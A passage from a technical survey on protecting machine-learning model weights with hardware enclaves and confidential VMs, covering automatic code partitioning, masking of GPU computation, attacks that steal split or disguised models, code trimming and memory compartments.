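The tools above either fix the goal of the split in advance or leave the choice to a person. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues, 2026) presents SPLITR, a tool that lets the developer choose what to minimise. SPLITR works on the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler system, so it can handle C, C++ and Rust. The developer labels some data as secret, and the tool infers the remaining labels. A solver then searches for a split that keeps the secrets inside the enclave and has the least code there, the fewest crossings, the smallest data transfers, or a compromise between code and crossings.

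For a program that checks one-time passwords, the split with the least code had 635 instructions in the enclave and 53 crossings. Minimising crossings instead reduced them to one and increased the code in the enclave by 15%, to 733 instructions. For OpenSSL, minimising crossings rather than code cut them from 393 to 187. The solver split several smaller programs in much the same way whatever the goal, because the rules for protecting secrets left it few options.

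Nuzzo and colleagues found that developers had to label only 0.03% of OpenSSL's instructions as private. Some of the other code must also run inside the enclave because it handles data derived from the secrets, but the solver still has a good deal of choice about where to place the rest. It has less choice with Memcached, where the secrets reach most of the program's own functions.

For SPLITR, Nuzzo and colleagues also describe a simplified version of LLVM code and prove that, in a correctly labelled program, changing the secrets can't change anything the host sees in memory outside the enclave. They prove a weaker property for programs that release information deliberately, such as a password check that has to reveal whether the password was right. Their rules also stop a program if it calculates an address that leads from public memory into secret memory, or the reverse, but they don't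 prevent errors within one region, so a flaw can still corrupt one secret with another.

The proof addresses a weakness of Glamdring, whose guarantees depend on an analysis that has no such proof. But it doesn't show that the developer has labelled the right data. Because it is about a simplified language, it also doesn't rule out mistakes in the tool or in the Open Enclave development kit the tool uses. Van Bulck and colleagues found five classes of flaw in an earlier version of that kit.

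Language models might help with the labels. *Towards Secure Program Partitioning for Smart Contracts with LLM's In-Context Learning* (2025) applies one to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, by giving it examples in its prompt instead of additional training. A language model may be good at recognising that a variable called "seed" holds a key, which ordinary program analysis can't infer from the code's structure, but it may also miss a secret. Rules like SPLITR's could then check that the labelled data stays inside the enclave, but they wouldn't detect a missing label.

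### Mistakes in the labels

If a developer forgets to mark a secret for Glamdring, the tool may leave it in ordinary memory, where the host can read it. On a library OS, the same data starts inside the enclave, so the developer's oversight alone doesn't expose it, though the program may still leak it by writing it to an unprotected file or network connection. Running the whole program in the enclave therefore has an advantage for teams that don't know exactly where their secrets go.

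Defenders of partitioning acknowledge that it depends on annotations. Lind and colleagues list correct annotations among the assumptions behind Glamdring's guarantees, and argue that developers can often find the right places easily, for example at well-known input and output functions. Shinde and colleagues write that they "blindly trust" the analyst's annotations. A program may need few annotations, as Memcached's two show. Choosing those two still required knowledge of the program, and an update that adds a new command or file format may require new ones.

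The earlier objection that a program's own boundary gets less review than a shared one is plausible, but it rests on reasoning, not measurement. It is also weaker for programs split automatically than for those split by hand. Glamdring uses the same code generator for every program, so researchers can examine the generator once, and a fix helps all its users. They would still have to examine the calls specific to each program.

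To reduce these risks, Brenner and colleagues advise developers to keep the number of calls low and make each call as specific as possible, so that the host has little room to manipulate it. They also concede that automatic partitioning was "not mature enough" to find the best split, which is notable because Kapitza, one of the group, had worked on Glamdring. SPLITR partly addresses this problem with a solver, but the solver's split is best only for the goal and labels it receives.

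Tsai and colleagues, who designed the library OS Graphene-SGX, also accept that dividing a complex application among several enclaves may improve security. They recommend running the whole application on Graphene-SGX first, then letting developers reduce the TCB as needed. Civet, a tool for Java, combines the two approaches. According to Yuhala and colleagues, it splits the application and puts the trusted part in an enclave with a Java virtual machine and Graphene-SGX. The enclave then holds less of the application but still contains the general-purpose virtual machine and library OS.

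## Experiments in splitting neural-network inference

Glamdring could leave most of a networking library outside the enclave because that library hardly touched Memcached's secrets. A neural network can leave much less outside when its weights are the secret, because most of its computation takes place in linear layers, which multiply a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights. Between them, non-linear layers apply a fixed function to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found in *Slalom* that the non-linear functions took only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network. Language models also have an attention step that combines intermediate results without reading weights, but each of their layers multiplies by weight matrices too.

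A tool that follows the secret through the program would therefore put the whole model and its numerical library inside the enclave. Developers who want to use an ordinary, unprotected GPU have to let the host see some of the weights or give the GPU disguised numbers. Their main motive is speed. Tramèr and Boneh put an unprotected GPU at 50 or more times the speed of an enclave. Disguising the numbers reliably would also shrink the TCB considerably. PyTorch's GPU code, NVIDIA's driver and the closed CUDA libraries could stay outside, because they would never handle the real weights.

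### Masking a layer's input

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix W has the rows (2, 5) and (1, 4). For the input x = (3, 1), the layer computes

xW = (3×2 + 1×1, 3×5 + 1×4) = (7, 19).

With Slalom's method, the enclave can have the GPU do this multiplication without revealing x:

1. Before the query arrives, the enclave picks a random mask r, say (10, 20), and computes rW = (40, 130).
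2. When x arrives, the enclave adds the mask and sends x + r = (13, 21) to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (47, 149).
4. The enclave subtracts rW and gets (7, 19).

This works because (x + r)W = xW + rW. Non-linear functions lack this property, so the enclave applies them and then masks the result with a new r for the next layer. The values x, r and rW must stay inside the enclave. Slalom calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime, which makes every masked value equally likely whatever the input was, so the masked value gives the GPU no information about x. Each mask can be used only once, because subtracting two inputs masked with the same r would give the difference between the original inputs.

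The enclave must also detect wrong results from the host. It picks a secret random vector s, say (1, 2), and computes Ws = (12, 9) in advance. If the output y is correct, multiplying y by s gives the same number as multiplying x by Ws, which is 45 in this example. A host that doesn't know s is very unlikely to find a wrong output that passes. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this check takes about 8,000 multiplications, while the layer itself takes nearly 17 million.

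Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as an enclave that ran the whole network, or 6 to 20 times as many if it checked results without hiding the input. However, computing rW takes as many multiplications as the layer does. Masking moves this work earlier but doesn't remove it, so it suits a server with idle time between bursts of queries. The enclave also has to exchange a lot of data with the GPU, more than 50 megabytes per image with VGG16.

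Tramèr and Boneh found it hard to port TensorFlow to SGX, so instead of putting a general-purpose framework in the enclave, they wrote a small C++ library on top of Eigen, an existing package for matrix arithmetic.

Slalom does not hide the weights W, which the GPU needs unencrypted. Tramèr and Boneh designed it for a server that owns the model or runs a public one, where the secret is the user's input. *SpliTEE* (2026) makes the same assumption for large language models and aims to hide a user's prompt from the provider, who owns the weights and can see everything on the GPU. Neither scheme helps a company that wants to hide its weights from the owner of a rented machine.

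### Keeping only some layers inside

Several research groups have tried to protect model weights by keeping the most sensitive layers in the enclave and running the rest unprotected on the GPU. They assumed that the exposed layers would reveal little more than the model's answers do. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on five representative schemes, each of a different kind.

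Their attacker owns the device and can read everything outside the enclave. The enclave returns only the predicted label for each image, without the model's confidence in it, and the attacker can submit only a few queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the model's architecture and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
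2. He replaces the public weights with the victim's weights wherever these are exposed.
3. He trains the resulting model on the victim's answers to his queries.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the stolen copy classified test images correctly. They also tested membership inference, in which the attacker guesses whether a particular image was in the training data. The table gives averages for three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four image collections, relative to an enclave that holds the whole model:

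| What the enclave holds | Scheme | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| A random 20% of layers | SOTER | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28× | 1.39× |
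| Private additions to a public model | TEESlice | 1.23× | 1.00× |
| The whole model | none | 1.00× | 1.00× |

With ResNet18 and a dataset of 100 kinds of object, for example, the copy was right 15% of the time when the whole model was inside the enclave and 82% when none of it was. With the five existing schemes for splitting the model, it was right 70% to 79% of the time.

The ratios partly reflect the small number of queries. With more, an attacker could copy even a fully protected model better, and the ratios would shrink. On a face dataset, the copy of a fully protected model was already right 45% to 49% of the time, and the unprotected model was only about twice as accurate. But the five schemes came much closer to no protection than to full protection, however one expresses the numbers.

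Putting more layers in the enclave helps, but to match full protection against model stealing, the four adjustable schemes had to keep an average of between 82% and 95% of the computation there. A scheme that protected the last layers needed the entire model inside in 8 of 12 tests, though in three others less than 40% was enough. Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict how much a model would need without running the attacks.

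They attribute the problem to the owner dividing the model only after fine-tuning, when a public model has been trained further on private data. By then the private data has changed every layer, so any layer left outside the enclave reveals something about that data.

Their remedy, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The public model stays unchanged and serves as a backbone. The owner adds small private layers, called slices, that connect the backbone's layers, and trains only these. The training procedure then removes the least important slices as long as the model keeps at least 99% of the original accuracy. When the model runs, the GPU handles the backbone's linear layers, while the enclave handles the slices and the non-linear functions. Masks and checks like Slalom's protect the data passing between the GPU and the enclave.

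TEESlice kept about 5% of the computation inside the enclave on average. It ran 6 to 47 times as fast as the whole model in an enclave, while an unprotected GPU ran 37 to 76 times as fast. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.34% for ResNet18 and VGG16. It rose for AlexNet in most tests because the backbone was a more capable network.

TEESlice works only if most of the model can be public. A company that adapts an openly published model could use it, but one that trained its own model from scratch has no public backbone to leave outside the enclave. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) also object in *VECODI* that slices spread over many layers force the processor to switch often between protected and unprotected code, and that the enclave still needs inference code to run them.

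A later paper on the same system, *TEESlice* (2024), argued that splitting would remain useful after GPUs gained their own protection, partly because that protection did not cover several GPUs working together. That reason no longer holds, because Asad and Grunseid have run a confidential VM with eight GPUs.

### Disguising the weights

The enclave can instead give the GPU all the weights in disguised form. It could add a random matrix M of the same size to the weight matrix W, but it would then have to compute xM for every input x to correct the GPU's answer. That takes as much work as computing xW directly. Fast schemes therefore use masks with a simple structure, which attackers look for.

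Early schemes multiplied each column of W by its own secret number and shuffled the columns. The columns of the example matrix are (2, 1) and (5, 4), so the GPU might receive (15, 12) and (4, 2). Each column still points in its original direction, because 15 is to 12 as 5 is to 4. Fine-tuning usually changes these directions only slightly, so an attacker who has the public version of the model can match each disguised column to the public column that points most nearly the same way. Wang, Dong and colleagues used this method in *Game of Arrows* (2025) to attack schemes for splitting large language models, and then proposed a stronger disguise called ArrowCloak.

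ArrowCloak also adds a multiple of one secret vector v to every column. In the example, v could be the sum of the two columns, (7, 5):

1. The enclave turns the first column into 2×(2, 1) + 1×(7, 5) = (11, 7) and the second into 3×(5, 4) + 2×(7, 5) = (29, 22). It swaps them and gives them to the GPU.
2. For the input (3, 1), the GPU returns (109, 40).
3. The enclave multiplies the input by v, which gives 26.
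4. It recovers the outputs as (40 − 1×26)/2 = 7 and (109 − 2×26)/3 = 19.

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the enclave needs about 12,000 multiplications and divisions to recover the result. Wang and colleagues reported 2.83 times less overhead on a real SGX processor than when the whole model ran inside the enclave.

The vector v, the multipliers, the order of the columns, and the layer's true inputs and outputs all have to stay in the enclave. With two suitable inputs and the matching outputs, anyone could solve for the four weights of the example. Solving for the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs would take 4,096 such pairs, but a language model produces one pair for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so a few long queries would supply enough. A scheme that protects weights therefore has to mask the intermediate results as well.

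Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak about a year after its publication. Their attack uses the fact that every column contains some multiple of the same vector:

1. The attacker applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the dominant directions in a matrix, to the disguised weights. The strongest direction is approximately that of v.
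2. He removes this direction from both the disguised columns and the public model's columns.
3. He pairs the remaining columns by direction, using each column exactly once.
4. For each pair, he estimates the multiplier and the amount of v, and reverses the disguise.

The rebuilt model keeps the changes from fine-tuning, because the attacker starts from the disguised columns and uses the public ones only as a guide. The attack needs no queries to the protected model. Liu and colleagues tested it on six combinations of model and task and matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The rebuilt versions of three classification models, including BERT and GPT-2, gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

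Wang and colleagues argued that reversing ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem on which cryptographers base some encryption methods. To prove this, they had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. According to Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations in a form similar to Learning with Errors, which proves nothing about how hard the equations are to solve.

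A disguise with more secret vectors is harder to remove. With 64 vectors, the rebuilt BERT model agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, it agreed on 48%, which is no better than guessing because the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative. But most of the weight matrices in BERT's attention step have 768 rows and 768 columns, so applying one takes about 590,000 multiplications per input. Correcting for 512 secret vectors would take about 786,000, so the enclave would do less work by running such a layer itself.

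Liu and colleagues assume in their main tests that the attacker has the exact public model the owner started from. A company that trained its own model from scratch is better protected, because the attacker can't match the model's columns to public ones. But the first step of the attack requires only the disguised weights, so the attacker could probably still undo part of the disguise. The tested models were also far smaller than current large language models.

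Newer papers report better results. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, builds a dense mask from a few small factors. In their tests, inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times for a model wholly inside the enclave, and a stolen copy was no more accurate than with full protection. LoRO's masks have the same kind of low-rank structure that Liu and colleagues exploited, so the scheme should be tested against a similar attack before anyone relies on it. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) split the language model LLaMA-2, keeping the components they consider critical to privacy in the enclave and sending the heavy computation to the GPU.

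In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe earlier schemes as either offering guarantees but running slowly, because they call the enclave so often, or running fast but insecurely. The record supports this. For a company with valuable weights, disguising them removes millions of lines of GPU software from the TCB, but their secrecy then depends on a mask that the host can study indefinitely. The company can patch a flaw in PyTorch, but it can't take back disguised weights that the host has already copied.

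### Moving the inference library out of the trusted part

Kiri and colleagues reduce the trusted code on a microcontroller without disguising any weights. The chip has Arm's TrustZone-M, which divides it into a Secure World for keys and other critical functions and a Normal World for all other software. Developers would ordinarily put the inference code in the Secure World, where a flaw in the numerical library could expose the device's keys and update mechanism as well as the model. This arrangement is the baseline, with 34,865 lines of trusted code.

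VECODI runs the inference code in the Normal World's memory, and a small trusted part in the Secure World changes who can access that memory:

1. The trusted part checks the hash of the inference code, locks the memory that holds it and decrypts the private weights into another locked area.
2. For each inference, it verifies the user's signed request and checks that the user has not exceeded the limit set by the model's owner.
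3. It switches off interrupts, unlocks the memory and starts the inference code. The chip has only one processor core, so no other software can run and read the weights in the meantime.
4. When the code finishes, the trusted part erases its working memory and locks the rest again. It can also sign a proof that this code and model produced this result.

The trusted part has 1,523 lines of code, or 4.4% of the baseline, and stays the same for every model and numerical library. The count covers four functions and excludes the firmware beneath them. Protection added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of 1,161 milliseconds, and a signed proof took another 230 milliseconds.

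These measures protect the weights from a compromised operating system, limit how many queries an attacker can use to copy the model, and keep flaws in the inference code from affecting the Secure World. But the inference code still works with the decrypted weights and can write to the Normal World's ordinary memory. Kiri and colleagues make the model's owner responsible for ensuring that this code doesn't leak the weights. The numerical library is therefore still part of the TCB for the weights. The smaller figure covers the code that must be correct to protect the device's keys.

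The test model took up only 76 kilobytes, and Kiri and colleagues protected just its last three layers, about half of the total. Zhang and colleagues had found that protecting only the last layers gives little security, but VECODI also lets the owner protect the whole model.

The method would not transfer directly to a large language model on a server. It relies on stopping all other software during an inference, but a server has many cores, needs interrupts for its network and disks, and handles many queries at once. Kiri and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, whereas the owner of a cloud server has physical access to it. A server could still keep its signing keys and query limits in a small part that the numerical code can't reach. This would protect the keys, but not the weights, from a flaw in PyTorch.

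### What a model server can leave outside

Some parts of a model server never read the weights, so developers can move them out without exposing or disguising any weights. None of these experiments tested such a split on a complete server. The following division is therefore based on which data each part needs:

| Part of the server | Can it run outside? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | yes | The host already controls the network |
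| Request scheduling | yes | The inside must check any memory positions the scheduler assigns |
| Splitting text into tokens, decoding images | yes | Both steps come before the model |
| Logging | yes | The inside must send only fixed kinds of message |
| Turning tokens into vectors | no | The table of vectors is part of the weights |
| Layers and intermediate results | no | They contain or reveal weights |
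| Choosing the next token | no | The full list of probabilities reveals more than the chosen token |
| Enforcing query limits | no | The host could otherwise query the model without limit to copy it |

The boundary falls within text processing. Splitting text into tokens requires only a public or replaceable vocabulary, but the next step, the embedding layer, looks up a learned vector for each token. The embedding layer, decoder layers and output layer, which *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) lists as a language model's three main parts, all contain weights.

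This division protects the weights but lets the host read customers' queries and the model's answers. If customers also need protection from the host, the company can put the code that handles their text in a second enclave that never receives the weights. A customer who exploits a flaw in that code might read other customers' queries, but would still have to break into the first enclave to reach the weights.

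That boundary can be very simple. The code outside the enclave sends a list of token numbers and receives one token number at a time. Memory addresses and complex data structures, which caused many of the flaws Cloosters and colleagues found in their audit, do not cross it. This design would also have kept two of the recent vLLM flaws away from the weights, since an image decoder would run outside the enclave and the code inside would reject tensors sent by customers. A model that accepts images needs a second format for pixel values, but this can be just as strict.

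How much a split reduces the lines of code in the enclave depends on the numerical code. If PyTorch stays inside, so does Python, and moving vLLM out hardly changes the total. If a compiled program such as llama.cpp does the arithmetic instead, the enclave doesn't need Python, and the scheduler and web server can still run in Python outside it.

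## Experiments in shrinking or dividing the code inside

A company can also reduce the risk to the weights while keeping its whole inference server inside the enclave. It can remove code that the server never runs, along with any flaws in that code. It can also divide the enclave so that most of the remaining code can't reach the weights, which limits what an attacker gains from the flaws still there.

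### Finding code that never runs

Software engineers call unneeded code bloat. Some of it is dead code, which no input can reach. Other code is bloat only in certain uses. For example, PyTorch's code for calculating gradients is needed for training but not on a server that only answers queries.

Removing such code by reading the source is impossible for NVIDIA's closed libraries. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, therefore built a tool, Negativa-ML, that works on compiled library files:

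1. It runs a sample workload and records which CPU functions the workload uses.
2. To find the GPU routines in use, it watches a single function in NVIDIA's driver software. The CPU has to call this function, with the routine's name, before it first launches a routine.
3. It looks up where the used code is stored in the library files. A GPU routine can start other routines without involving the CPU, and the tool doesn't see these. But NVIDIA's compiler puts them in the same block as the routine that starts them, so the tool keeps the whole block.
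4. It discards blocks compiled for other types of GPU.
5. It overwrites the unused code with zeros and makes sure that the remaining code still loads at its original addresses.

Zhang and Ali-Eldin tested the tool on PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers, a library for running language models. It removed up to 72% of the CPU code and up to 75% of the GPU code, which made the files up to 55% smaller. A tenth of the library files contained up to 90% of the bloat.

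These cuts are large, but they don't make the server small enough to review. The enclave server in the earlier tally has about 3.9 million known lines of C, C++ and assembly. Removing 72% of them would leave 1.1 million, along with more than two million lines of Python, which Negativa-ML doesn't remove. The formula that Jain and colleagues fitted to vulnerability records predicts about 40% fewer reported flaws after a 72% cut. Some of the removed GPU code was harmless anyway, because it was compiled for another type of GPU and could never have run on that server.

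Trimming also affects attestation, because a trimmed copy of cuBLASLt has a different hash from the file NVIDIA published. The company can put the new hash in its list of expected values, but an outsider would have to repeat the trimming to confirm that nothing else changed.

### Vulnerabilities in unused files

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) counted the known vulnerabilities that disappear when unused files are removed. They examined 15 machine-learning containers, which are packages that hold a program and all the files it needs. They ran a workload in each container, logged its system calls and classed every file the workload never opened as bloat.

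Bloat made up as much as 80% of a container's size and accounted for 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities. Most of the bloat was in machine-learning packages, but most of the vulnerabilities were in general-purpose ones.

The second range overstates the gain in security. An attacker can't normally exploit a flaw in a file that the server never opens, so the flaws that threaten the weights are mainly the other 1% to 34%. Removing unused files does have other benefits, because it leaves fewer tools for an attacker who has already broken in and spares the company from updating packages it doesn't use. The containers were general-purpose images with software from 2020 to 2022, so a company that carefully assembles its own image would have less to remove.

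Removal tools can break the software they shrink. DockerSlim, a widely known tool for shrinking containers, deleted GPU libraries that the programs needed. Cimplifier failed on some containers because it missed files that complex workloads opened, so Zhang and colleagues had to modify it.

Cimplifier and Negativa-ML use sample runs to determine what a program needs, so they may remove code for rare cases. A customer who sends an image in an unusual format could then crash the server. The company would have to test the trimmed server with malformed and rare queries as well as ordinary ones, and trim it again after every update.

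### A guest kernel for one program

Developers can trim Linux in similar ways, but Kuvaiskii and colleagues point out that almost all such work aims to protect the kernel from applications. A confidential VM's kernel also needs protection from the host, which trimming provides only incidentally.

A unikernel avoids the problem by starting from very little. It combines one application with only the operating system functions that it needs and runs the result as a virtual machine. Gramine-TDX, the library OS turned guest kernel, follows this approach but runs unmodified Linux programs. Its designers preferred simple code to fast code:

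- It has three device drivers, for network connections, files and the console. Two helper programs on the host do the rest of the file and network work.
- The file driver handles one request at a time, and all three drivers share one interrupt.
- The layout of memory is fixed at startup, and there is only one hardware configuration that the kernel accepts.

While the system is running, the host can reach it only through five queues in shared memory, three device regions and that one interrupt.

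For attestation, Intel's TDX software measures a small virtual BIOS, the BIOS measures the lower layer of the kernel, and that layer measures a configuration file called the manifest. The manifest contains the hashes of the library OS, the application and its libraries, so a verifier who recognises the manifest's hash knows which files the VM will accept.

Kuvaiskii and colleagues compared Gramine-TDX with Linux running directly on the same machine:

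| Workload | Performance of Gramine-TDX |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning frameworks, on average | overhead below 10% |
| PyTorch with many threads | overhead up to 24% |
| A LLaMA language model on candle, a small Rust framework | overhead up to 87% |
| Redis, a database held in memory | overhead of 35% to 61% |
| Web server with 10-kilobyte pages | 6% to 7% of normal speed |
| Copying files | 5% to 6% of normal speed |

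Linux in a TDX VM ran candle no faster than Gramine-TDX did, so the candle result is less bad than it looks. Gramine-TDX suits programs that mostly calculate, such as an inference server that has already loaded its weights, though loading them would be slow. With 64 gigabytes of memory and four virtual processors, a Gramine-TDX VM also took 17.7 seconds to start, compared with 7.9 for Linux in a TDX VM. With one gigabyte, Gramine-TDX started faster, in 2.8 seconds compared with 6.7.

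The PyTorch test ran an unmodified copy of the framework, but only to classify an image on the CPU with AlexNet, a small network. Gramine-TDX allows only one process, so a server that calls a separate compiler while running would not work. Most cloud customers couldn't use Gramine-TDX. According to Kuvaiskii and colleagues, they would have to rent a whole physical machine, because TDX did not let a customer start one protected VM inside another.

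Gramine-TDX also partly divides the code inside the VM. The kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode and the application in user mode, so a faulty library can't overwrite the kernel's tables. Gramine's SGX version lacks this protection. The division doesn't protect the weights from a faulty library, however, because they are in the application's own memory.

### Tags on memory pages

Memory protection keys, a feature of recent Intel processors, can divide the application's memory too. They work as follows:

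1. The page table, which records where each page of a program's memory is stored, also holds a four-bit tag for each page. The tags divide the memory into as many as 16 domains.
2. Each processor core has a 32-bit register with two bits for every domain. They specify whether the running code may read and write the domain, only read it or do neither.
3. Whenever code reads or writes memory, the processor compares the page's tag with the register. If the register forbids the access, the processor stops the code and reports a fault.
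4. To move from one compartment to another, the program executes an instruction called WRPKRU, which changes the register.

The check in step 3 adds almost no overhead, and the switch in step 4 usually takes fewer than 30 processor cycles. Entering or leaving an enclave takes about 8,000 cycles, according to Brenner and colleagues.

WRPKRU needs no special privilege, so any code in the program can execute it and give itself access to every domain. The operating system, which for an enclave belongs to the untrusted host, can also defeat the division because it controls the page table and can change the tags.

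### Guarding the library OS from the application

Melara and colleagues used memory keys in EnclaveDom to protect a library OS from the application that shares its memory. The developer writes a policy that lists which data each function may read or change, and EnclaveDom denies all other access to the protected data.

In their version of Graphene-SGX, one domain holds the table of open files and another holds records about the file system. Wrappers around 32 system calls open the domains each call needs and close them when it returns. The application needs no changes.

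Melara and colleagues wrote a malicious library that tried to overwrite the table of open files. The write succeeded on ordinary Graphene-SGX, but with EnclaveDom, the processor blocked it and the program crashed.

The EnclaveDom paper also measured five system calls. EnclaveDom's work took up about half the time of three short calls that mainly look up file records, making them about twice as slow. It took up 6.4% of the time for opening a file and 0.8% for mapping one into memory. The extra records needed only 1.2 kilobytes. An inference server makes few such calls relative to its arithmetic, so EnclaveDom would probably slow it only slightly.

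The prototype stops code that uses a wrong address, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can run WRPKRU. Melara and colleagues suggest scanning the enclave's code for stray copies of the instruction. An attacker could also ask the operating system to change the tags, so they suggest monitoring system calls in the kernel. This monitoring relies on the host's kernel, which an enclave isn't supposed to trust.

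### When the host helps the attacker

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A Hardware-Software Co-design for Efficient Intra-Enclave Isolation*, showed on a real machine that a malicious host can break this kind of division. Suppose that an enclave keeps a secret key in domain 1 and that an attacker controls a library limited to domain 2:

1. The library tries to read the key, which causes a fault.
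2. The host's operating system handles the fault and changes the tag on the key's page from 1 to 2.
3. The host resumes the library, which can now read the key.
4. The host changes the tag back, so the rest of the enclave notices nothing.

The host could also switch off memory keys before the library runs. Gu and colleagues carried out both attacks successfully.

LightEnclave, the proposed remedy, requires changes to the processor. For every enclave page, SGX already keeps a record that the host can't alter. LightEnclave adds the page's tag to this record and to the enclave's measurement. When the processor translates an address, it compares the recorded tag with the one in the page table and stops the enclave if they differ. It also won't enter the enclave if the host has switched off memory keys.

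LightEnclave's software controls what can change the register. The host could set it before entering the enclave, so the code at each entry point sets it again. The processor saves a copy of the register when the enclave is interrupted, and LightEnclave keeps this copy in a domain that ordinary compartments can't access. It also scans the compiled code byte by byte for WRPKRU, the instruction that writes the register, because the same bytes can occur by chance inside a longer instruction. Where it finds them, it rewrites the code.

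The only remaining copies of WRPKRU are in a trusted manager and in "gates", short pieces of code that switch from one compartment to another. A gate loads a secret number before it changes the register and checks the number afterwards. An attacker who jumps into the middle of the gate doesn't have the number, so the check fails.

Separating encryption keys from the rest of a small network server slowed it by up to 2%. Isolating SQLite, a database library, added up to 4% overhead when the test only inserted records and almost none otherwise. Compartments can also replace separate enclaves. Starting a small new process on Graphene-SGX took 1,773 milliseconds with its own enclave but only 32 in a compartment.

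These results don't show that the protection works in practice, because no processor in the tests had the changes. Gu and colleagues tried most of the changes on Intel's SGX emulator, which could not imitate the check that stops the four-step attack, the comparison of tags during memory access. They measured speed on a real processor and added an estimated 19 cycles for each entry into the enclave.

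### Compartments in confidential VMs

The attack by a colluding host should not work in a confidential VM, because the guest kernel controls the page table and keeps it in memory that the host can't alter. Memory keys in such a VM therefore don't need new hardware to resist the host, but the program has to trust the guest kernel.

With a guest kernel, the company can also divide the code into ordinary processes, each with its own memory. Gu and colleagues note that communication between processes is slow enough to discourage this. The slowdown should be small for a language model, because the part that reads queries and the part that runs the model exchange only short lists of token numbers.

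Some projects also place a compartment beyond the guest kernel's reach. They use AMD's SEV-SNP, a technology for confidential VMs with several privilege levels inside one VM. Kuvaiskii and colleagues describe three:

- COCONUT SVSM runs a small service module at a more privileged level than the guest kernel. It can hold a virtual security chip, for example, but developers have to write programs for it or adapt existing ones.
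- Hecate puts a hypervisor inside the VM, between the host and an unmodified guest. The hypervisor is a specially configured Linux kernel, so the added layer is itself large.
- NestedSGX builds on the COCONUT approach to run isolated SGX-style enclaves inside the VM.

Intel's TDX lacks these privilege levels but has a partitioning feature. Kuvaiskii and colleagues suggest that Gramine-TDX could serve as the small hypervisor for this feature, but have not built this.

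A protected module could hold the disk encryption key or the key that signs the server's answers. It could not easily hold the weights while the model runs on a GPU, because PyTorch and the CUDA libraries would have to work inside the module, and NVIDIA's driver runs in the guest kernel.

### A flaw in the request parser

Suppose the inference server has a C++ parser that unpacks customers' queries. Each query includes its own length, and the parser uses that number without checking it. A customer who gives a false length can make the parser overwrite its own memory and run the customer's code.

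If the enclave has no compartments, this code can search the memory for the weights and copy them to the host, where an administrator posing as a customer can collect them.

Suppose one compartment holds the weights and the code that multiplies them, another holds the parser, and only token numbers pass between the two. The following table, derived from the designs above, shows whether the attacker can reach the weights, assuming they are in main memory.

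| What the attacker does | No compartments | Memory keys on existing SGX | LightEnclave | Separate processes in a confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the parser read a wrong address | yes | no | no | no |
| Runs his own code, including WRPKRU | yes | yes, unless the developer removes or guards every copy | no | no |
| Has the host change the tags | not needed | yes | no | no |
| Exploits the code that runs the model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
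| Exploits the layer that enforces the division | not needed | yes | yes | yes |

Even where the division holds, it has the same limits as a separate enclave for customers' text. The attacker can still read other customers' queries, and the part that holds the weights has to enforce the query limit. But switching between compartments is faster than crossing between enclaves.

On a GPU server, memory keys alone don't protect the weights, because the tags cover only main memory and code in the same process as the GPU software can fetch the weights back from the GPU. The company has to put the parser in a separate process and deny that process access to the GPU.

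The TCB for the weights is still large with compartments, because it includes PyTorch, all the other software that handles the weights, and whatever enforces the division: the library OS in EnclaveDom, the trusted manager in LightEnclave, or the guest kernel in a confidential VM. But the code that reads hostile queries, where several of the recent vLLM flaws occurred, no longer has direct access to the weights.

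Python makes the division harder. In a server like vLLM, the code that handles queries and the code that calls PyTorch are both Python. If they share an interpreter, their objects are mixed in the same memory, so page tags can't separate them. PyTorch's compiler is also a problem for LightEnclave, whose compartments can execute code but not write it. The trusted manager would have to scan every newly compiled routine before allowing it to run.

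Neither Melara and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report a test with PyTorch. Gu and colleagues came closest, using Python 3.7 for small cloud functions that detected faces and analysed the tone of text. The evidence for shrinking the code is better because Negativa-ML trimmed PyTorch and vLLM, though not inside an enclave. For a company with a full PyTorch server, separate processes in a confidential VM are the most practical way to divide the code, because they require no new processor and no changes to PyTorch.

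## Deployed systems that hold model weights

Companies that run large models under hardware protection in 2026 mostly use a confidential VM connected to GPUs that have their own protected mode. According to *OTRO*, Microsoft, Meta and Google are deploying such systems at production scale.

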